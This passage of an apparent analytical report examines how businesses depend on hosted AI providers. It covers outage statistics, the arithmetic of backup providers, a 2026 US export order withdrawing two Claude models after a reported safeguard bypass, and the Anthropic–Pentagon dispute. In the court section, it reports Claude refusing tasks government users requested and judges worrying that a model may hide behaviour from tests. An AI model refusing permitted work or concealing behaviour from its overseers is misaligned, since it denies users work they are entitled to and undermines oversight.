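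Ookla's threshold is ten times each service's median for the whole period, which makes a fast-growing service look worse. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from the middle of July, so its early months pulled its median down. By March 2026, a minor fault could have produced enough complaints to pass the threshold just because Claude had many more users. The same rule makes ChatGPT look better, because its median was high from the start and a day counts only if a great many people report a fault. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in the quarter, yet it accounted for four of the five days with the most reports for any AI app in the data, including one with about 68,000 in December 2025.

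User reports have other weaknesses as a measure of downtime. The number of reports depends on the time of day and on whether people have seen news of an outage. It doesn't show how long a service was down or what share of requests failed. A company's software may send thousands of failed requests overnight without anyone opening Downdetector. People also blame the wrong service, which may have happened with Gemini on 3 September.

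Status pages have the opposite problem, because the company that failed decides what to publish. They usually give the times an incident began and ended, but "elevated errors" may mean that one request in twenty failed or that nearly all did. OpenAI's status page dated the errors from about 7:58, according to Rigsby, about 15 minutes after the routing error began.

Neither kind of record gives a dependable uptime percentage, so the calculations below assume that a provider is down 0.5% of the time. That is 43.8 hours a year, or about fifteen outages as long as Claude's on 3 September. This is a reasonable assumption for a service under strain, since Claude would have reached 0.5% that quarter if each of its 39 disruption days had included just 17 minutes of complete failure.

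### How much a backup helps

If two providers fail independently, and each is down 0.5% of the time, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. But providers may share a data centre, a network supplier or a surge of traffic. If each is down for a fraction *d* of the time, and they share a fraction *s* of that downtime, both are down for roughly

*sd* + ((1 − *s*)*d*)²

The first term is the shared downtime, and the second is the time when unrelated faults overlap. When *s* is 0.1, the first term is 4.4 hours a year and the second is 11 minutes, or about 4.6 hours in total.

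The table also includes a self-hosted model that is down 2% of the time, four times as often as either provider, and whose outages are unrelated to theirs. The table assumes that switching is instant and that the backup can do all the work.

| Arrangement | Time per year with nothing working |
|---|---|
| One provider | 43.8 hours |
| Two providers, independent | 13 minutes |
| Two providers that share 1% of their downtime | 39 minutes |
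| Two providers that share 10% of their downtime | 4.6 hours |
| One provider and a self-hosted backup | 53 minutes |
| Two providers that share 10%, and a self-hosted backup | 5 to 6 minutes |

Even in the bad case, a second provider is well worth having because it removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. Beyond that, avoiding shared causes of failure matters more than making each system reliable. A self-hosted backup that fails independently of the main provider could be down for a tenth of the year and still protect a firm as well as a second provider that shares a tenth of its downtime with the first. The best argument for self-hosting as a defence against outages is that it can work even if the firm runs its machines less reliably than Anthropic or OpenAI, as it almost certainly would.

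The 3 September outages suggest that assuming full independence is too optimistic, at least for Claude and Grok, which were down together for 166 minutes that morning. If each was down 0.5% of the time and they failed independently, that much overlap should take more than twelve years to build up. But the comparison depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each service is down 2% of the time, chance alone would produce about 3.5 hours of overlap a year, and 166 minutes would not be unusual.

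The self-hosted rows also depend on the firm having enough machines for its full load. A firm that normally sends 10,000 requests an hour to a provider might own machines that can handle only 2,000. During an outage, it would have to choose which work to continue, and the rest would have no backup. Buying enough machines for the full load is expensive when the extra ones would be used for only about 44 hours a year.

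The open-weight model may also be worse at the task. Cornelißen argues that this matters less than people expect, because a modest local model can complete code, summarise documents and draft tests. That seems right for short tasks that a person checks, but less convincing for a long job in which an AI agent makes hundreds of decisions. A weaker model may go wrong halfway through and create more work than the outage would have. Even an equally capable backup may not have a record of what the first model had already done, so the job may have to start again.

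Switching to a backup can also fail. If an untested switch fails one time in ten, a firm with one provider and an otherwise perfect backup still loses about 4.4 hours of service a year, nearly as much as it would with two providers that share a tenth of their downtime. Spending an afternoon testing the switch may therefore help as much as looking for a more independent supplier.

### Do firms have backups that work?

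There seems to be no good survey of how many firms keep a tested backup for their AI services. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, cites a survey in which only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Governance covers much more than backups, so this only hints that tested backups are rare. Dai's comments to ITPro also hint at this. He urged companies to plan for using several models and for working without any, "instead of assuming frontier AI services will always be available".

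Insurance may not cover losses from outages like these. Trout and colleagues estimate that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a fault at one could cause claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at these providers for now, because the industry can't yet insure them. Even under a policy that covered such losses, a typical waiting period of 8 to 12 hours would have ruled out claims for all three outages on 3 September.

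Contracts usually don't stop a firm from switching AI providers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But getting another model to do the same job takes work. A prompt that a team has refined over months for one model may get worse answers from another, and a program that relies on replies in a particular format may stop working. Somebody has to rewrite the prompts, rerun the tests and check the results, then repeat some of this whenever either provider changes its model.

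Published figures for this cost are scarce, but *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes the work involved at a bank. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, explains that banks can't test every new model on their own data because they must first assess the model's security, investigate the provider, agree on how it will handle data and set up access controls. Using the model in operations requires further legal, privacy and compliance reviews. A bank could do all this in advance for one backup, but not during a three-hour outage. Hudson also warns that a model with a high general score may do poorly on a specific kind of financial work, so a bank can't safely choose its backup from a public ranking.

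The largest known switch between AI providers took months. In June 2026, about three months after falling out with Anthropic, the US Department of War said it had switched at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Fortune (2026). The department had a political reason to make the move look easy, and it did not say how well the replacements worked. Even by its own figure, up to a third of the work could still have been on Claude.

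Software can make the switch itself much faster. Cornelißen recommends storing the provider's address in a configuration setting, so staff can change it in minutes without altering and redeploying the program. Some firms send every request through a gateway, a program that automatically picks a working provider. But the gateway can also fail, and all of the firm's AI traffic passes through it.

An open-weight model has an advantage here that a closed one can't match, because the backup can run the same weights at a second host or on the firm's own machines. The prompts and most of the tests then carry over. The two copies share any flaws in the weights, but such flaws don't usually cause outages. The drawback is that the firm has to use an open-weight model every day, even for work that a closed model might do better.

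Few firms will think three hours without AI justify much of this. Cornelißen favours local backups but agrees that one such morning is no reason to rebuild everything around them, because hosted models are stronger, cheaper to start with and available nearly all the time. Cornelißen suggests that a team first identify which tasks stop when the service does, then arrange a separate backup only for those. A hospital's dispatch software would need one, but most office writing would not.

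If many firms arrange backups, the kind they choose will affect everyone else. Suppose that three providers each serve a third of the market and that every customer switches automatically to another provider when its own fails. If one provider fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each of those gets 50% more requests. If a second provider fails under the load, the last one gets three times its normal traffic. Backup plans that are sensible for each firm can therefore spread an outage from one provider to the next. Providers could prevent this by keeping spare capacity or by turning new traffic away, although turning it away would leave those customers without their backup. A firm that falls back on its own machines adds nothing to the surge, so its backup also gives some protection to firms that don't have one.

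## The US order that withdrew two Claude models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed off for nearly 19 days, although there was no technical failure. At the 0.5% downtime rate used in the calculations above, ordinary outages would take about ten years to add up to as many hours.

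### From release to return

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Any customer could use Fable 5, which has filters that block requests likely to help someone break into computers. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations look for weaknesses in software so that they can repair them first.

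Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, so even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

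The order did not mention American users, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but a Canadian engineer in Seattle looks the same as an American one. Many people also reach Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may see only that company's account. If 10 million foreigners had tried to use the model, even a check that missed only one in a thousand would have let 10,000 through, in breach of the order. The company announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). All its other models stayed available.

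The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The approved list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

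Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions. A firm that had tested the model on 10 June would have had to test it again in July.

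### A private letter under export law

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that no such review took place in this case.

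The letter gave two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Export law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to a foreign engineer in California.

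It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Claude's customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as not an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. Mayer Brown adds that the military intelligence rule names specific countries, yet the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter targeted the models rather than any particular output, even though the department has said that potential access does not count as a release.

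No judge ruled on these objections. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order but dropped the case once the models were back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government could therefore send a similar letter to another provider. If that shutdown also lasted less than three weeks, it might well end before a court could rule.

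### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models' abilities. Anthropic says the letter gave no details. The company replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It later tested several weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, were among those that found the same ones.

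Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, and it ran these tests itself. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. According to Axios, the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Kessler told Congress that the department based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, but did not say what the evaluation found.

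The general worry was reasonable. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and only filters separate it from Fable 5. If someone had found a way past all the filters, withdrawing the model at once would have been sensible. But the public evidence describes a much smaller problem, and the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added one classifier and promised closer cooperation.

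In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability. If Kimi K2.7 could already do what worried the department, shutting down Fable 5 did not keep that ability from any intelligence service.

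### How much harm it did

The shutdown probably did little economic damage, though there seems to be no published estimate. Fable 5 had been on sale for little more than three days, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which most had presumably been using the week before. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That claim is hard to believe because Legion had operated without the model until 9 June, although an AI start-up may suffer if its competitors think it has fallen behind.

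The withdrawal caused more trouble for companies whose software switches to the newest model automatically, a group singled out in another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These companies could have been using Fable 5 without anyone having decided to, and had to find every program that called it. Buying the model through several clouds did not help, because Anthropic also withdrew it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

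Security teams lost more than office workers, since Opus 4.8 could not replace Mythos 5. Axios reported that the loss had hindered the cyber defences of American allies. But Anthropic had been giving selected organisations an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April. They could presumably go back to it, since Anthropic had promised that other models would be unaffected.

The same order would have disrupted firms much more after six months of use. Suppose a firm moves one process a week to Fable 5, and switching each one to a different model takes an engineer three days of rewriting prompts and checking results. The firm would have had almost nothing to undo on 12 June, but after 26 weeks it would have 78 engineer-days of work. Four engineers would need about four weeks to do it, so the models would be back before they finished. A bank would also need legal and privacy reviews, unless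 it had already approved a substitute. After six months, the firm might also be using Fable 5 for long tasks that Opus 4.8 could never do well, with no earlier method to go back to.

Competition would have offset part of this. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a customer who lost Fable 5 in December would have had better alternatives than in June. The customer would have lost less capability, though moving the work would have cost more.

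However, other American providers are a poor backup when the US government orders a model withdrawn. OpenAI also had to show its GPT-5.6 models to officials before their wider release, and Axios reported that the company called these reviews unsustainable. A firm that pays for both Claude and ChatGPT has no protection if one order covers both companies.

### The "kill switch" argument

European officials treated the shutdown as a warning about dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "not a security risk" and that the shutdown showed why it needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an official from the United Arab Emirates said that partners should help set such controls instead of having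 them imposed.

Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council, a national advisory body, declared in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch", the power to turn off a foreign country's digital services remotely, was now a reality. It gave two earlier examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. The council thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, was unlikely. But it warned that keeping data and computers in France would not stop the United States from shutting off an American service that runs on them.

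AI models may also disappear faster than other services. Fable 5's customers had no notice. By contrast, *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites statements that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after a kill switch was triggered, which would leave time for diplomacy.

Four months later, Reiners (2026) argued in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the fear was overblown. Writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, Reiners described officials as responding hastily to a reported jailbreak with export controls, the only tool they had. Reiners also argued that the White House could coerce its allies without forcing some of the most profitable US companies to stop selling.

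The order hit American customers too, which is a good argument against the idea that Washington was practising for a deliberate cut-off of Europe. That is much less reassuring for a firm that needs its software to work. A hospital that loses a model for 19 days faces the same disruption whether or not the government meant harm. If officials acted in haste with an unsuitable tool, they could do so again, because self-interest is better at preventing deliberate threats than mistakes.

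Reiners also thinks the United States could easily calm the fear by guaranteeing access, which it has so far refused to do. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain. France had dropped its objections after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign. His first request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but he did not get it.

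### The American case against digital sovereignty

At about the same time, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, an attack on the idea of national self-sufficiency. Its target is the United Nations, and it mentions neither Europe nor the June order. If forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, Helberg argues, they will get forty copies of last year's technology in markets too small to support them. He wants countries to buy the best technology from partners they trust and put their effort into something new. He gives the example of 5G. The United States had no national champion to build the radio equipment, so American companies bought it from allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over it.

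Helberg is probably right about the cost. Few countries could afford to train a model as good as Fable 5, and one that was a year behind would be a poor return on billions of euros. But his 5G example weakens his argument. The radio equipment stands on the buyer's own masts and keeps working if the seller's government changes its mind, at least until it needs parts or updates, so it is more like a downloaded model than one used over the internet. His argument depends on partners continuing to supply each other, and Reiners observes that he does not discuss why Europeans have begun to doubt that they will.

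The order may also have hurt the exports that Helberg wants to promote. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order to the Snowden leaks of 2013, which revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. Kerry was acting Commerce Secretary at the time of the leaks and recalls that foreign customers started looking for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration changed its surveillance rules, but the distrust continued.

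### What has changed since

The main American policy, an executive order of 2 June 2026, came before the shutdown. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before its release. At the July hearing, Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow this route. The system is still formally voluntary, but the shutdown of Fable 5 gives developers a reason to take part.

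Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Jailbreaks would be rated on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale might therefore have prevented the June order, but the government is not obliged to use one.

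Allies still get access case by case. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, but ENISA did not get it, Techzine reported. OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Leaders of the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June, but Reiners writes that American controls have only tightened since then. That seems too strong because the June order is no longer in effect, although the government now looks at new models earlier than it used to.

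### Would self-hosting have helped?

The order worked because everyone who used Fable 5 depended on one company to supply it. To withdraw an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, the government would have to order each of them to stop using it. Reiners expects this to attract Europeans to Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which he considers comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run.

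In June 2026, self-hosting would have made little difference to most users. A firm that ran an open-weight model kept the abilities it had the day before, and so did a firm that went back to Opus 4.8. Nobody could download Fable 5 to run it themselves. For the routine security work in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7 would apparently have done just as well. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 had no equal, there was no open-weight substitute for the hardest work.

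The benefit depends on how much an order covers. The table compares the June order with an imaginary one that bars American companies from supplying any AI or cloud service to Europe.

| What a European firm uses | June 2026 order | Imaginary order against Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from Anthropic or through a cloud | Stops | Stops |
| An older Claude model | Works | Stops |
| A rival American provider | Works | Stops |
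| An open-weight model on an American company's cloud | Works | Stops |
| An open-weight model on a European company's cloud | Works | Works |
| An open-weight model on the firm's own hardware | Works | Works |

Even the options in the last two rows leave the firm partly dependent on the United States. The machines need advanced chips, most of them American designs, and the US government already restricts chip exports. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology. After a cut-off, the firm might not be able to replace or add chips. The model would also become outdated if Chinese developers stopped publishing new weights, or if their government told them to stop.

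Whether a firm should pay for this protection depends mostly on how likely it thinks a broad cut-off is. Suppose a self-hosted backup costs €200,000 a year and would prevent the entire €5 million loss the firm would suffer from six months without any American AI services. The backup would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above 4%. Reiners would presumably put the chance well below that, and even the French council calls a large, lasting cut-off of ordinary services unlikely. A marketing agency can reasonably take the risk, but a power grid operator or a health ministry may not be able to, because its losses would be far higher and would fall on other people too.

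Self-hosting also can't provide a capability that no published model has. After the order, Fortune wrote that China can offer its own models to customers who want to leave American ones, while Europe has "no real answer". The French council wants European governments to reserve part of their public computing capacity for frontier research, and to favour European suppliers when they buy. That would take years, and Helberg would call it a waste of money. Until the plan succeeds, a European security team that needs the best available model will have to ask an American company for it, and sometimes the American government as well.

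## Who controls the provider: OpenAI in 2023, Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and by Monday most of the staff were threatening to leave. Businesses that had built products on OpenAI's models started looking for alternatives in case the company collapsed, although its service kept running. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) clashed over how the military could use Claude. Agencies and contractors that had no part in the dispute had to stop using the model. Neither crisis began with a technical fault, so customers could not have predicted either one from the provider's uptime record.

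### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. When the board fired Sam Altman, it said a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples (O'Brien, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, 2023). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of later reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes one example. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

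*OpenAI's meltdown* (Confino, 2023) reports that OpenAI went through three chief executives in three days. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, the dismissed chief executive, and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal. OpenAI then announced that Altman would return under a new board.

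More than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over the weekend, Palazzolo reported in The Information. Others approached Google or considered Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, according to Fortune (2023). Many looked at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which sold access to OpenAI's models. Switching to Azure was probably easiest, because a customer's prompts would still work and Microsoft's engineers ran the service. One founder considering a switch to Azure had chosen OpenAI for "its perceived stability".

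A hundred worried customers were few compared with the two million developers OpenAI said it had that month, and asking a rival for a price is not the same as leaving. OpenAI's team told developers to expect no downtime, according to ThePrompt, a newsletter that published instructions for switching anyway. A hosted model can run for days without a chief executive, but it needs engineers to keep running for long. Another report in Fortune (2023) warned that if so many employees left, OpenAI might be unable to offer its services reliably. Nearly all of them stayed, so this was never tested.

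OpenAI has since changed its board and its legal form. Toner and two of the other directors who had dismissed Altman left the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation could therefore still force out a chief executive against investors' wishes, but it is less likely to try because its directors know how the staff and Microsoft reacted in 2023.

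### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches the strike itself.

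In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted to keep the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

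Both positions had some merit. Anthropic knew better than any general how its model failed. But an army can't easily base its plans on software whose supplier may have its own view of which lawful missions are acceptable.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March.

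### What agencies and contractors stopped using

Many agencies acted before the six months were up. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the president told agencies to stop, health department staff received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used an Anthropic model.

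Officials gave contractors conflicting accounts of the ban's scope. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The formal designation covered only products and services for the department's national security systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers and could use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. But an internal Pentagon memo of 5 March ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and applied the ban to all defence contracts.

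Companies reacted to the wider reading. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work has nothing to do with weapons. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying. Trade associations told the court that their members had to redesign products for the military and did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped produce.

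The Pentagon itself had more time to stop using Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out the contradiction in requiring the company to supply Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but civilian agencies could use it again.

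Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that open bargaining over contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. One piece of evidence was a 4 March email in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, said the two sides were "very close" to a deal, two days after he wrote the memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

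The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The decision depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary sense of skilfully controlling something, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. In dissent, Judge Henderson argued that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks that Congress's wording refers to different threats from those the majority identified using the dictionary.

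Different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions, and that the company had a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favour, a small sample that leaves out cases in which the full court declined to step in. The ban on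 defence work stands until the court acts.

### When a supplier's influence counts as a risk

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure Claude would do what it needed, and the majority accepted that this uncertainty was a security risk under the statute.

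The incidents behind this argument look minor in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The dispute over the operation came from one Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But the general premise is sound, because the company that trains a model decides much of how it behaves.

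A provider can use this influence while a model is running or before delivering it. Most Claude customers are exposed to both, but the Pentagon was exposed only to influence before delivery. Anthropic delivered a fixed copy that ran on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute that the company couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. On 17 March, Michael warned the California court that Anthropic might turn Claude off during an operation, but he did not repeat that claim in his next statement a week later. The Pentagon already had much of the independence that self-hosting provides, even though Claude is a closed model.

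The remaining issue was Anthropic's influence during training. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas said at the May hearing that, leaving aside the "kill switch", the model was still unpredictable. Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry was that a future version might contain hidden behaviour that tests would miss. That could be true of any large model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The department also tests every new version and decides whether to install it.

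Self-hosting an open-weight model gives a user some protection against influence during training. The user can keep one version for as long as it works, and can retrain it to remove unwanted refusals. But nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, so the user still has to trust the developer. If the Pentagon ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 on its own servers, it would not be bound by Anthropic's terms, but it would have much more reason to worry about what happened in training.

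Another provider would have solved the contract dispute, since Hegseth said others were willing to accept his terms, but it would not have removed the uncertainty about training. A provider that accepts a customer's terms may also change its mind later. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* compares the dispute to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. A customer is better protected with two working providers than with one agreeable provider.

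Ordinary businesses would benefit most from better contracts. A contract can set a minimum notice period and let the customer keep using a particular model version until that period ends. The firm imagined earlier, which had moved 26 processes to one model, needed four engineers for about four weeks to move them to another. With 180 days' notice it would finish with months to spare, but with five days' notice it would go more than three weeks without some of those processes. A guaranteed month's notice would prevent nearly all of that loss, and would be little burden on the provider unless it is severely short of computing power.

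A contract with an AI provider doesn't protect a company whose own customer objects to that provider. Even with a perfect Anthropic contract, a defence contractor would have had to stop using Claude in its work for the Pentagon. Running a local copy of Claude wouldn't have helped either, because the ban applied to Anthropic's products wherever they ran, so the contractor would have needed a model from another developer.

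The appeals ruling also makes some contract terms dangerous for suppliers. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department finds unreasonable. Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, which seems the better answer to the Pentagon's concern. The government replied that it had to act quickly, but that is hard to reconcile with keeping Claude for another six months.

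### Windsurf and GPT-4o

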